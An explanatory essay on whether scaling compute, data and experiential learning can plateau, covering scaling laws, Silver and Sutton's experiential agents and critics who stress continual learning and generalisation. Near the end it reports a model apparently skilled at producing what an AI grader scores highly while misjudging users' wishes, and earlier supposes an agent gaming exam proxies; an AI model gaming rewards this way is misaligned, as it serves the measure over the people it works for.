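# Whether scaling and learning from experience can plateau, and what a lasting plateau would show

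## The claim that scale and experience are enough, and what counts as a plateau

The sufficiency thesis is the claim that scale plus learning from experience will take artificial intelligence to general or superhuman ability without any other kind of ingredient. "Scale" means larger models, more computing power ("compute") and more data. "Experience" means the results of a system's own actions, rather than examples people have written. General intelligence has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, in many fields. The thesis drives much current investment, but it has prominent critics. A July 2026 article in Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it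 isn't enough*, describes a handful who left leading AI companies to build something else.

A plateau would be relevant to this dispute. It is a period in which capability stops rising, or nearly stops, even though the inputs keep growing. Whether a flat stretch counts as a plateau depends on what the inputs are and how researchers measure capability.

### How current systems learn

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first pretrained on a huge body of text, code and other data. At each point, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example "the cat jumped on the", which narrows down the next word a good deal but doesn't settle it. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its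 behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in it.

Pretraining loss is the finished model's average error on data it has not seen. For a single token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text is "the cat jumped on the table" and the model gave "table" a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of one tenth it is 2.30, and at certainty it is zero. Some developers report the same quantity as log-perplexity. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its internal code. Other developers use other test data, so figures from different companies are hard to compare.

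Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The system acts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. For example, a coding model writes a program and an automatic checker runs tests on it. If the program passes, training strengthens the choices that produced it.

Experiential learning is learning from the results of a system's own actions rather than from human-made examples. It overlaps with RL, but an RL reward can be just a person's opinion. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast an expert's approval of a health assistant's advice, given before anyone knows its effects, with a reward that measures those effects through the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Their working example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated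 a hundred million more by trying steps in a proof system and seeing which ones held.

Continual learning means learning during use, adding new skills while keeping old ones. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that follows one person's sleep and diet for months and changes its advice as the patterns change. They observed that language models typically carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, still lists continual learning among the limitations of current systems.

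These definitions imply a disagreement about what RL can add. OpenAI's post describes RL, along with prompting and fine-tuning, as a way of drawing out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If that description is complete, progress in pretraining limits what RL can deliver. Silver and Sutton regard experience as a source of knowledge that no human text contains. If they are right, experience could keep adding ability after pretraining levels off.

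### The scaling law and the four inputs

The quantitative core of the thesis is an empirical regularity called a scaling law. In its basic form:

loss = irreducible loss + A / C^a

C is the amount of compute used for training, counted in arithmetic operations. The irreducible loss is the part that no model can remove, because the data are partly unpredictable. For example, even complete knowledge of cats in general wouldn't determine whether a particular cat jumped on the table or the bed. The rest is the reducible loss, A / C^a. The constant A sets its size for a given amount of compute, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute increases.

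If a = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another factor of ten cuts what remains by 11%, leaving 79% of the original. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The total loss falls more slowly. If half of it was irreducible to begin with, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers it by only about 5%.

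So the formula gives diminishing returns but no plateau. Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, for ever. Plotted against money on ordinary axes, the curve soon looks almost flat, even though the loss is still falling exactly as the law predicts. The loss would depart from the law if it stopped falling by its usual fraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the law as a local empirical model because different training regimes have different slopes. Nobody has proved that the law must hold at budgets larger than those already tried, and OpenAI says it does not know where the floor is.

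*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) credits early versions of the law to Cortes and colleagues in 1993 and Hestness and colleagues in 2017. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made it central to language modelling in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found smooth power laws over more than six orders of magnitude, but noted that the loss has to flatten out before it reaches zero. They fitted their compute exponent, about 0.050, without an irreducible term, so its use in the calculation above is illustrative. Henighan and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms "irreducible" and "reducible" loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

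Kaplan and colleagues counted data as one part of scale, next to model size and compute. For the argument about plateaus it helps to count data separately, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) restates their formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If D stops growing, the term B / D^β stays constant however large the model becomes.

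Architecture, the design of the network, is the third input in dispute. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss barely changed. *Fast and Simplex* cites more recent findings that most proposed changes to models and training methods shift the loss curve without changing its exponent. These findings fit the sufficiency thesis, but they cover only changes tried so far.

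Neither formula includes experience, the fourth input. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. They scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the difference came from RL. Someone tracking only the loss would have concluded that progress had stopped.

### Three versions of the thesis

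The most modest version of the claim is that more compute, data and experience will keep producing more capable systems. It leaves open how capable those systems will eventually become. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a narrow form of it, the "weak scaling hypothesis" that loss falls as a power law in compute, and observe that a flattening loss curve would refute it.

A bolder version holds that today's methods are enough to reach general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues separate this from the question of whether gains will continue, because progress can continue without leading to general intelligence. Capability could rise for decades towards a limit short of general intelligence. It could also plateau after passing human ability, in which case today's methods would still have been enough. Scaling maximalists, as Sarma and colleagues call them, believe both that gains will continue and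 that today's methods are enough. They expect current architectures and AI-assisted research to deliver general intelligence as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, with algorithmic improvements playing a minor part.

In the loosest version of the claim, scale and experience are enough once researchers have found better learning algorithms. Silver and Sutton are close to this position. They believe present technology is a strong enough foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and they expect work on experiential agents to produce new algorithms. A plateau is weak evidence against this version, because its defenders can answer that researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

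The thesis also lacks a clear boundary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates business-as-usual scaling from "algorithmic paradigm shifts", which are sharp departures from the present recipe of pretraining a large model, training it further and giving it more computation when it is used. An RL method that learns more from each trial is clearly an improvement within the recipe. A system that wasn't pretrained on human text would depart from the recipe, yet it might learn only from experience at scale. If it succeeded, critics could say it had supplied a missing ingredient, supporters could say it had vindicated the thesis, and the facts would not settle the disagreement. So a claim about what a plateau shows needs to specify which version of the thesis it addresses.

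### Four conditions for a plateau

A flat stretch counts as a plateau only if the inputs are still growing, the score is still below the best possible, enough time has passed, and whoever claims the plateau specifies the range of tasks it covers.

Two kinds of measure come up often in this debate. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models can still be compared after any single benchmark has become too easy. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need to do the task.

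A stall in capability counts as a plateau, rather than a shortage of inputs, only if inputs such as compute and investment are still growing. The International AI Safety Report includes OECD scenarios for 2030, and in one of them progress stalls. The possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, but also poor access to compute and a large drop in investment. If investment falls and capability stops rising, the stall doesn't show whether more investment would have raised capability further.

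"Growing" has to mean growing by multiples, because under the scaling law each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. According to the same report, training compute has recently grown by a factor of about five each year. With a = 0.05, that removes nearly 8% of the reducible loss annually. If compute only doubled each year, the reduction would fall to a little over 3%, even if the methods worked as well as before.

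That last case is a slowdown, in which capability still rises but more slowly. The OECD has a separate scenario for slower progress, which it compares to the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a widely used capability index, estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A return to 8 points a year would be a marked slowdown but far from a plateau.

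Curve-fitting tends to blur this difference. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to time-horizon data, places the point of fastest growth in June 2025, and concludes that a plateau soon is plausible. But an S-curve keeps rising after that point, and its ceiling is very hard to estimate. METR, the research organisation that produces the time-horizon data, objects to such fits in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because small differences in the early data can give wildly different ceilings. The S-curve paper's more useful suggestion is that total capability is the product of two curves. Gains from base models may have flattened while gains from reasoning kept the total rising, so total capability can keep growing even after one component has plateaued.

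A benchmark can show a plateau only if it leaves the best models room to improve. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, when human experts scored around 90%. A flat line after that is little evidence about the models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To get around this, its index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them. Such an index still needs some benchmarks that the best models find difficult, and these are becoming scarce. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".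 *From AGI to ASI* describes measuring progress in general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

Scores can stay almost flat for nearly a year during a period of rapid progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023, and the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By June 2026 the best score was 162.5. Part of the flatness is an artefact, because the best score to date can rise only when somebody releases a better model, so every gap between releases looks like a halt. A persistent plateau is one that outlasts several model generations and serious attempts to end it. None has met that standard so far. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that progress has overtaken each predicted plateau, but allows that one could still come.

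A claim about a plateau needs to state which tasks it covers, because AI ability varies so much between tasks. METR measures time horizons mostly on self-contained, automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. AI could therefore stop improving at work that depends on unwritten context and other people's judgement while still improving rapidly at programming. A report of a plateau and a denial of one could both be correct if they covered different work.

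## The case that scale and experience are enough

People who hold the sufficiency thesis disagree about where intelligence comes from. The large AI companies pretrain a model on human text and code, then use RL to draw out and extend what it has learned. David Silver, who was central to the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, think the decisive source is an agent's own experience. In their view, human data help a system improve quickly at first but later limit it. Both camps trust general learning methods and growing compute over hand-built knowledge. But Sutton more or less expects a lasting plateau in today's language models, which would surprise the companies.

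### Prediction first, then reinforcement learning

Jakub Pachocki states the companies' case most plainly in OpenAI's November 2026 post. He calls the pretrained model a "compressor", which here means a predictor, because a model can store a token in few bits if it assigns that token a high probability.

Better prediction can bring new abilities because some text is hard to predict without skills beyond spelling and grammar. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will give a high probability to the correct last line of a calculation, while a model that can't will have to guess. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, more of its remaining error comes from text that requires such skills.

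Pachocki's evidence is the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, or working through a problem in written steps, and OpenAI trained that ability further to make its reasoning models. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a lower loss, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

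When companies built reasoning models, pretraining produced a rough ability to reason and reinforcement learning (RL) made it reliable. A better pretrained model should therefore give RL more ability to build on.

This record is good evidence that more abilities will come, but weaker evidence that prediction alone produces them, because successive models also differed in size, data and later training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss. He also doesn't know what the next abilities will be. An ability that depends on information missing from the data, or on learning after release, might never appear no matter how low the loss goes.

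Researchers at the companies don't rely only on larger training runs either. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists four routes from general intelligence to superintelligence: scaling models and data, paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves AI. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining methods as soon as 2027. So part of the companies' confidence depends on methods that nobody has found yet.

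### The bitter lesson

Silver and Sutton's programme grew out of an argument about the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He argues that this happens because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan their projects as if the supply were fixed, which would make adding human expertise one of the few ways to improve a system. Over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those built on expertise.

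His examples come from four areas. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

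The essay also offers a theory of why progress plateaus. Sutton writes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but "in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress", until someone breaks through by scaling search and learning. On this theory, overcoming a plateau takes a more general way of learning, and adding a special module for the missing skill would make things worse.

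In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They used a simple method to turn an enormous amount of compute into ability, but they learn from a finite store of human knowledge. He also rejected the popular reading that algorithms don't matter. He wants sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation.

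The essay is incomplete evidence that scale and experience are enough. It reviews areas where general methods won but doesn't count general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed. Its history gives a reason to favor one kind of method over another, but it doesn't show that any existing method can reach general intelligence.

### Reward as a sufficient goal

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving one goal, the maximisation of reward. Their example is a squirrel trying to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, collect them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. Avoiding hunger therefore requires perception, planning, memory and social skill, without a separate goal for each.

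Silver and colleagues claim that in a complex enough world, almost any simple reward is enough to produce a wide range of abilities. This is stronger than claiming that a designer could pick a new reward for each ability, which is trivial because some reward can encode any given behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company that collects pebbles.

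They also conjectured that a powerful RL system learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire these abilities in practice. Their main evidence was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its reward in Go was zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal alone, it discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory. They gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need in a richer world, and acknowledged that it might need algorithms nobody has discovered.

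Critics soon objected. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and said its proponents kept asserting it instead of giving specific evidence. That criticism is fair to the squirrel story, since anyone can explain almost any ability after the fact by the reward it brings. The conjecture about RL agents is easier to refute, because an agent could get a rich environment and a great deal of training and still learn little. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) disputed that a single number is enough as a reward. *Reward is enough* (2021) had argued that one number can represent a weighted mix of goals and different attitudes to risk.

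Even if one number is enough to express an agent's goal, the agent may need some knowledge before it starts learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues accept that experience can't supply this kind of innate knowledge. Because evolution gave animals some of what they know, they are imperfect evidence that an agent can learn everything it needs within one lifetime.

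### The four features of an experiential agent

By 2025 language models had replaced game-playing agents as the centre of the field, and Silver and Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in response. They divide recent AI into three eras: simulation, in which RL mastered games; human data; and experience, which they believe is beginning. They expect agents in the new era to differ from chatbots in four ways.

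An experiential agent operates in one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It can pursue a goal months away and accept a loss today for a gain later. Besides producing text, it can run code, operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, or control a telescope or a laboratory robot.

The agent's rewards are "grounded", meaning they come from measured consequences. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidate signals, including costs, error rates, exam results and energy use. To keep such an agent useful to people, they suggest letting the user state a goal in words, which a neural network would convert into a mix of measured signals. For "help me learn Spanish", the reward might be the user's exam results. If the user is unhappy with the outcome, that feedback would adjust the mix.

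The last feature is planning from experience. The agent learns a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change and compare this with the predicted effects of other suggestions. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, the assistant could correct the model. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover more efficient ones.

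### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton argue that even a system that learns well from human data needs to learn from experience, partly because the supply of useful human data is running out. In April 2025 they judged that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", though OpenAI's later loss figures call that into question. Their other arguments would hold even if the supply were endless.

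An agent rewarded only according to people's opinions can't learn a better strategy that its raters undervalue, because choosing that strategy lowers its reward. More compute doesn't help, since the agent only becomes better at pleasing the same raters.

Another argument is that human data don't contain theorems and inventions that no one has come up with yet. *Reward is enough* argues similarly that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent can also learn mistakes from human data. If trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and if trained on that of 300 years ago, it would have reasoned in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent cut off from such tests becomes an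 echo chamber for existing human knowledge.

The argument about raters is the stronger of the two. Besides people's beliefs, text includes measurements, program outputs and experimental results that their authors did not fully understand, and a good enough predictor could find patterns in them that no author noticed. Silver and Sutton went too far when they wrote that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". By late 2026 OpenAI's language models were answering mathematical questions that had been open for years. In June 2026 Sutton was still arguing that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

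The mathematical results are evidence against that claim as stated, but they don't show that human data were enough, because the companies also train their models with RL. Silver and Sutton count RL on mathematical problems as an early form of learning from experience, so supporters of either programme can cite these results as evidence for it.

### A world too big to learn once

Sutton's deeper reason for wanting agents that never stop learning is the big world hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. According to Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute's summary of a talk by Javed, the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't represent the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) or the exact value of each situation.

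The world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't model each other completely, let alone everything else as well. So every agent has to approximate, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will fit another part badly. An agent therefore does best if it keeps adjusting to the part it is in. In the interview with Sequoia, Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

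Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate by program to supplement human text, "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. His interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had to notice and repair each mismatch between the simulator and the road. He also wants agents to plan with simulators, but ones that the agents build and correct themselves.

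The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect an adapting agent to beat a frozen one of the same size. It is less clear whether the agent's weights (the model's parameters) have to change for it to adapt. Current assistants adapt to a user through notes and documents placed in their context, the text a model processes when it answers. Javed accepts that context allows some of the adaptation but insists that the weights must change too. The hypothesis also gives the companies some support that Sutton doesn't mention. If the world is always bigger than the agent, a bigger agent always has more to gain from its extra capacity.

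### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton now run separate companies that take different approaches. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Three of those cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe the aim as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining.

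That approach relies more heavily on experience than the 2025 paper required. The paper's main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. AlphaZero is the precedent for starting without them, since it learned by playing against itself. Silver is still relying on scale as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

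When Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026, Sutton said that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas" (The Next Web, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). They want to solve catastrophic forgetting first, where updating a whole model on one new example damages what it has already learned. Javed told Sequoia that the coding tool Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users into one large update. A personal assistant that learns from one person's experience can't pool data this way.

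Their remedy is to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight. The step size sets how far the weight moves after an error. Most weights would hardly move, so old knowledge would survive, while a few relevant ones would change quickly. The system would also keep adding random units and retain the useful ones. Oak Lab's first tests gave a useful result on a small part of the problem. The Next Web reports that a method with selective updates of this kind learned the real pattern in noisy data, while standard training fit the noise.

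The full design is much more ambitious. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, describes an agent that invents its own concepts by repeating a cycle. It constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns a behaviour that accomplishes the task, learns what the behaviour leads to, and plans with that knowledge. The long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that ten years of hardware progress, with a doubling every 18 months, would give a factor of about 100. To reach 20 watts by then, the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today.

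Sutton thinks existing methods are not enough. In a 2025 lecture reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that most existing algorithms can't learn continually or learn how to learn, and that superintelligent agents would take several decades. He holds the loosest version of the sufficiency thesis, in which new algorithms are needed. He rules out other kinds of ingredients, such as hand-built knowledge of objects, space or other minds.

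### From games to the open world

Much of the evidence for learning from experience comes from games, where a learner has many advantages it lacks in the real world. The rules are exact, so a program can work out where any move leads without having to learn it. The result of each game is beyond dispute, losing does no harm, and the next game can start at once.

Silver and Sutton concede that agents of the game-playing era "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. In the interview with Sequoia, Sutton explains that AlphaGo could plan because its makers knew how the moves work, and that a proof checker plays the same role in mathematics. He overstates the case when he adds that no system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. MuZero, on which Silver worked, did so for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, though it too had clear scores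 and could retry without penalty. Javed more carefully says that no system has learned a model and planned with it using abstractions it discovered for itself.

Silver and Sutton reply that the starting point has changed. AlphaZero had no abilities outside its game, whereas a pretrained model can follow instructions, write programs and operate a computer. It will succeed at many real tasks some of the time, and RL can reinforce those successes. Mathematics and programming fall between games and real-world tasks. A proof checker is as strict as the rules of chess, but there are endless theorems to try to prove. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

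This reply works well for tasks with quick and reliable feedback. But it depends on human data, because the agent gets its breadth from pretraining on that data. Ineffable Intelligence can't use this reply if its system starts without human data. Such a system would need another way to move from simulation to the real world, which the game-playing agents did not do.

Rewards are also harder to get right outside games. Exam results are a proxy for knowing Spanish, and an agent that pursues them hard enough may teach exam technique instead. The proposed correction by user feedback relies on human judgement again, but it has the advantage that people judge outcomes rather than plans. A person can tell that a cake tastes good without being able to tell beforehand that the recipe is good. Where people can't judge the outcome either, as with a research programme that may take decades to produce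 results, human judgement again limits what the agent can learn.

Learning from experience also takes time. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs. If a health assistant needed as many outcomes, each took three months to observe, and a million people used it at once, collecting them would take 25 years. An agent that learned more from each outcome would need fewer, and a pretrained one might need fewer still. Silver and Sutton mention the slowness of physical experience as a safety benefit, because it naturally limits how fast AI can improve itself. It would also slow their own programme, and faster chips would not remove the delay.

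## The case that an ingredient is missing

A missing ingredient is a mechanism or kind of learning that current methods lack and that more of the same inputs would not supply. Critics of the sufficiency thesis have proposed several. According to Transformer, these critics all believe that evolution gave human minds some basic element of intelligence that training on text can't recreate. They disagree about what it is. If one of them is right, progress should stall on the tasks that need the ingredient and continue on the rest, so the stalled tasks would show which ingredient is missing.

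### Absent or inefficient

Some complaints about AI are about what it can't learn at all, and others are about how much practice it needs. Driving is an example of the second kind. A learner in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours at the wheel, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The road miles alone are over 130,000 times the learner's total.

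This ratio exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total includes every mile its cars have driven, which may be far more than they needed to learn. The teenager had also spent about 80,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances before learning to drive. At 30 miles an hour, 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours, so if the teenager's earlier hours count as practice, the ratio falls to about 80. Including the simulated miles would raise it again, and nobody knows how to count what evolution contributed.

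On any of these counts, Waymo's system learned to drive. It has a mechanism for learning from the road, but an inefficient one. If the mechanism were missing, extra miles would stop helping at some point. For example, a car that can't store anything about its passengers will have learned no more about a regular customer by the thousandth trip than by the second.

A mechanism counts as a missing ingredient only if it is absent. An inefficient mechanism improves with more input, and supporters of the sufficiency thesis expect more input.

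### Continual learning and lasting memory

Jerry Tworek led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and left the company in January 2026. He now believes that a system can't be generally intelligent unless it keeps learning. He said in a podcast interview that when current models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", because they have no good way to update their knowledge from the failure (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*).

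The weights of a language model are frozen when the developer releases it, so a chatbot's memory of a user is a set of stored notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, which leaves them prone to the catastrophic forgetting that Oak Lab wants to cure. Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

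More pretraining or RL before release improves a model but leaves it just as frozen afterwards. Tworek also doubts that developers could simply keep training a model after release. According to a summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he considers training so fragile that it takes enormous effort to keep a model from breaking down. People, by contrast, rarely become incoherent after hearing something new.

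Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI replies that if companies just keep scaling, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. Models can already hold a lot in context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. Developers can also attach a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, but this works for minor updates, not large changes in skill.

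Test results from 2026 support part of Lambert's reply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. Engineers added this memory without changing the model's weights. But the games are short, while a year in a job produces far more than 25 novels' worth of experience. Some of what people learn, like parallel parking, is also hard to put into notes.

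The games also show that part of Tworek's complaint is out of date. Stellar Moments summarises him as saying that a model solves a problem on its first approach or not at all. To finish these games, a player has to explore, infer the goal and change course as new information appears, and Astra does this well. The part of his complaint that still holds is that nothing Astra works out in one game improves its weights for the next.

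Tworek thinks general intelligence could still arrive by 2029, The Decoder reports. His company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms meant to go beyond pretraining and RL, and architectures meant to scale better than today's (The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). In August it was trying to raise up to $500 million, according to Axios (2026). Others are more optimistic. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within 2026, and Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" with better algorithms. Google's Titans design is a step towards a solution. It runs a small memory module beside a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights when something surprising happens.

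If Tworek is right, progress should stall on work that depends on know-how that builds up over months and is hard to write down. An AI bookkeeper would be hardly better in its sixth month at a firm than in its first week, apart from what it could look up. Scores on self-contained tasks would keep rising, because those tasks don't require a model to remember earlier work.

### Generalising from a few examples

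A person who has seen a few cases of something can often handle a very different case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that models generalise much worse than people do. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defined intelligence by this ability to generalise. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his view as measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has.

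Tworek sees "basically no limits" to what RL can do for a skill that developers choose to train, but thinks that models probably do much less well outside their training. He says each company therefore finds out what its last model was bad at, adds data for that, and releases a better model. This works, but each weakness needs its own data. Adding more data in this way widens the range of tasks that the training covers without changing how well the model copes with tasks outside that range.

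In November 2025, Sutskever predicted that models at a hundred times the scale would be noticeably better but not transformed (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025)). If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, so his prediction can't be fully tested until late 2028. It already looks doubtful, because within a year of the interview models went from solving olympiad problems to settling famous open problems. But nobody outside the companies can say how much of that progress came from scale and how much from new research.

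Chollet's tests have held up less well as evidence of a missing ingredient. In ARC-AGI-2, a system must infer the rule of a visual puzzle from a few examples. The winning score in the 2025 competition was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, using open-source AI with no internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3's games, at least, AI has met the efficiency half of that definition.

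Defenders of Chollet's view can object that the action count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. This is fair, but the count also leaves out everything people learned before they played. ARC Prize itself raises a more serious concern. The games are closed and deterministic, so a rule that worked once will work again, which is often untrue in the outside world. One competition result also favours the critics, because a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, so a good part of this skill evidently doesn't depend on scale.

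Outside puzzles, generalisation is still uneven. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The model may have failed to generalise from easily scored tasks to ordinary requests, or the reward may have been at fault, since Mowshowitz finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly.

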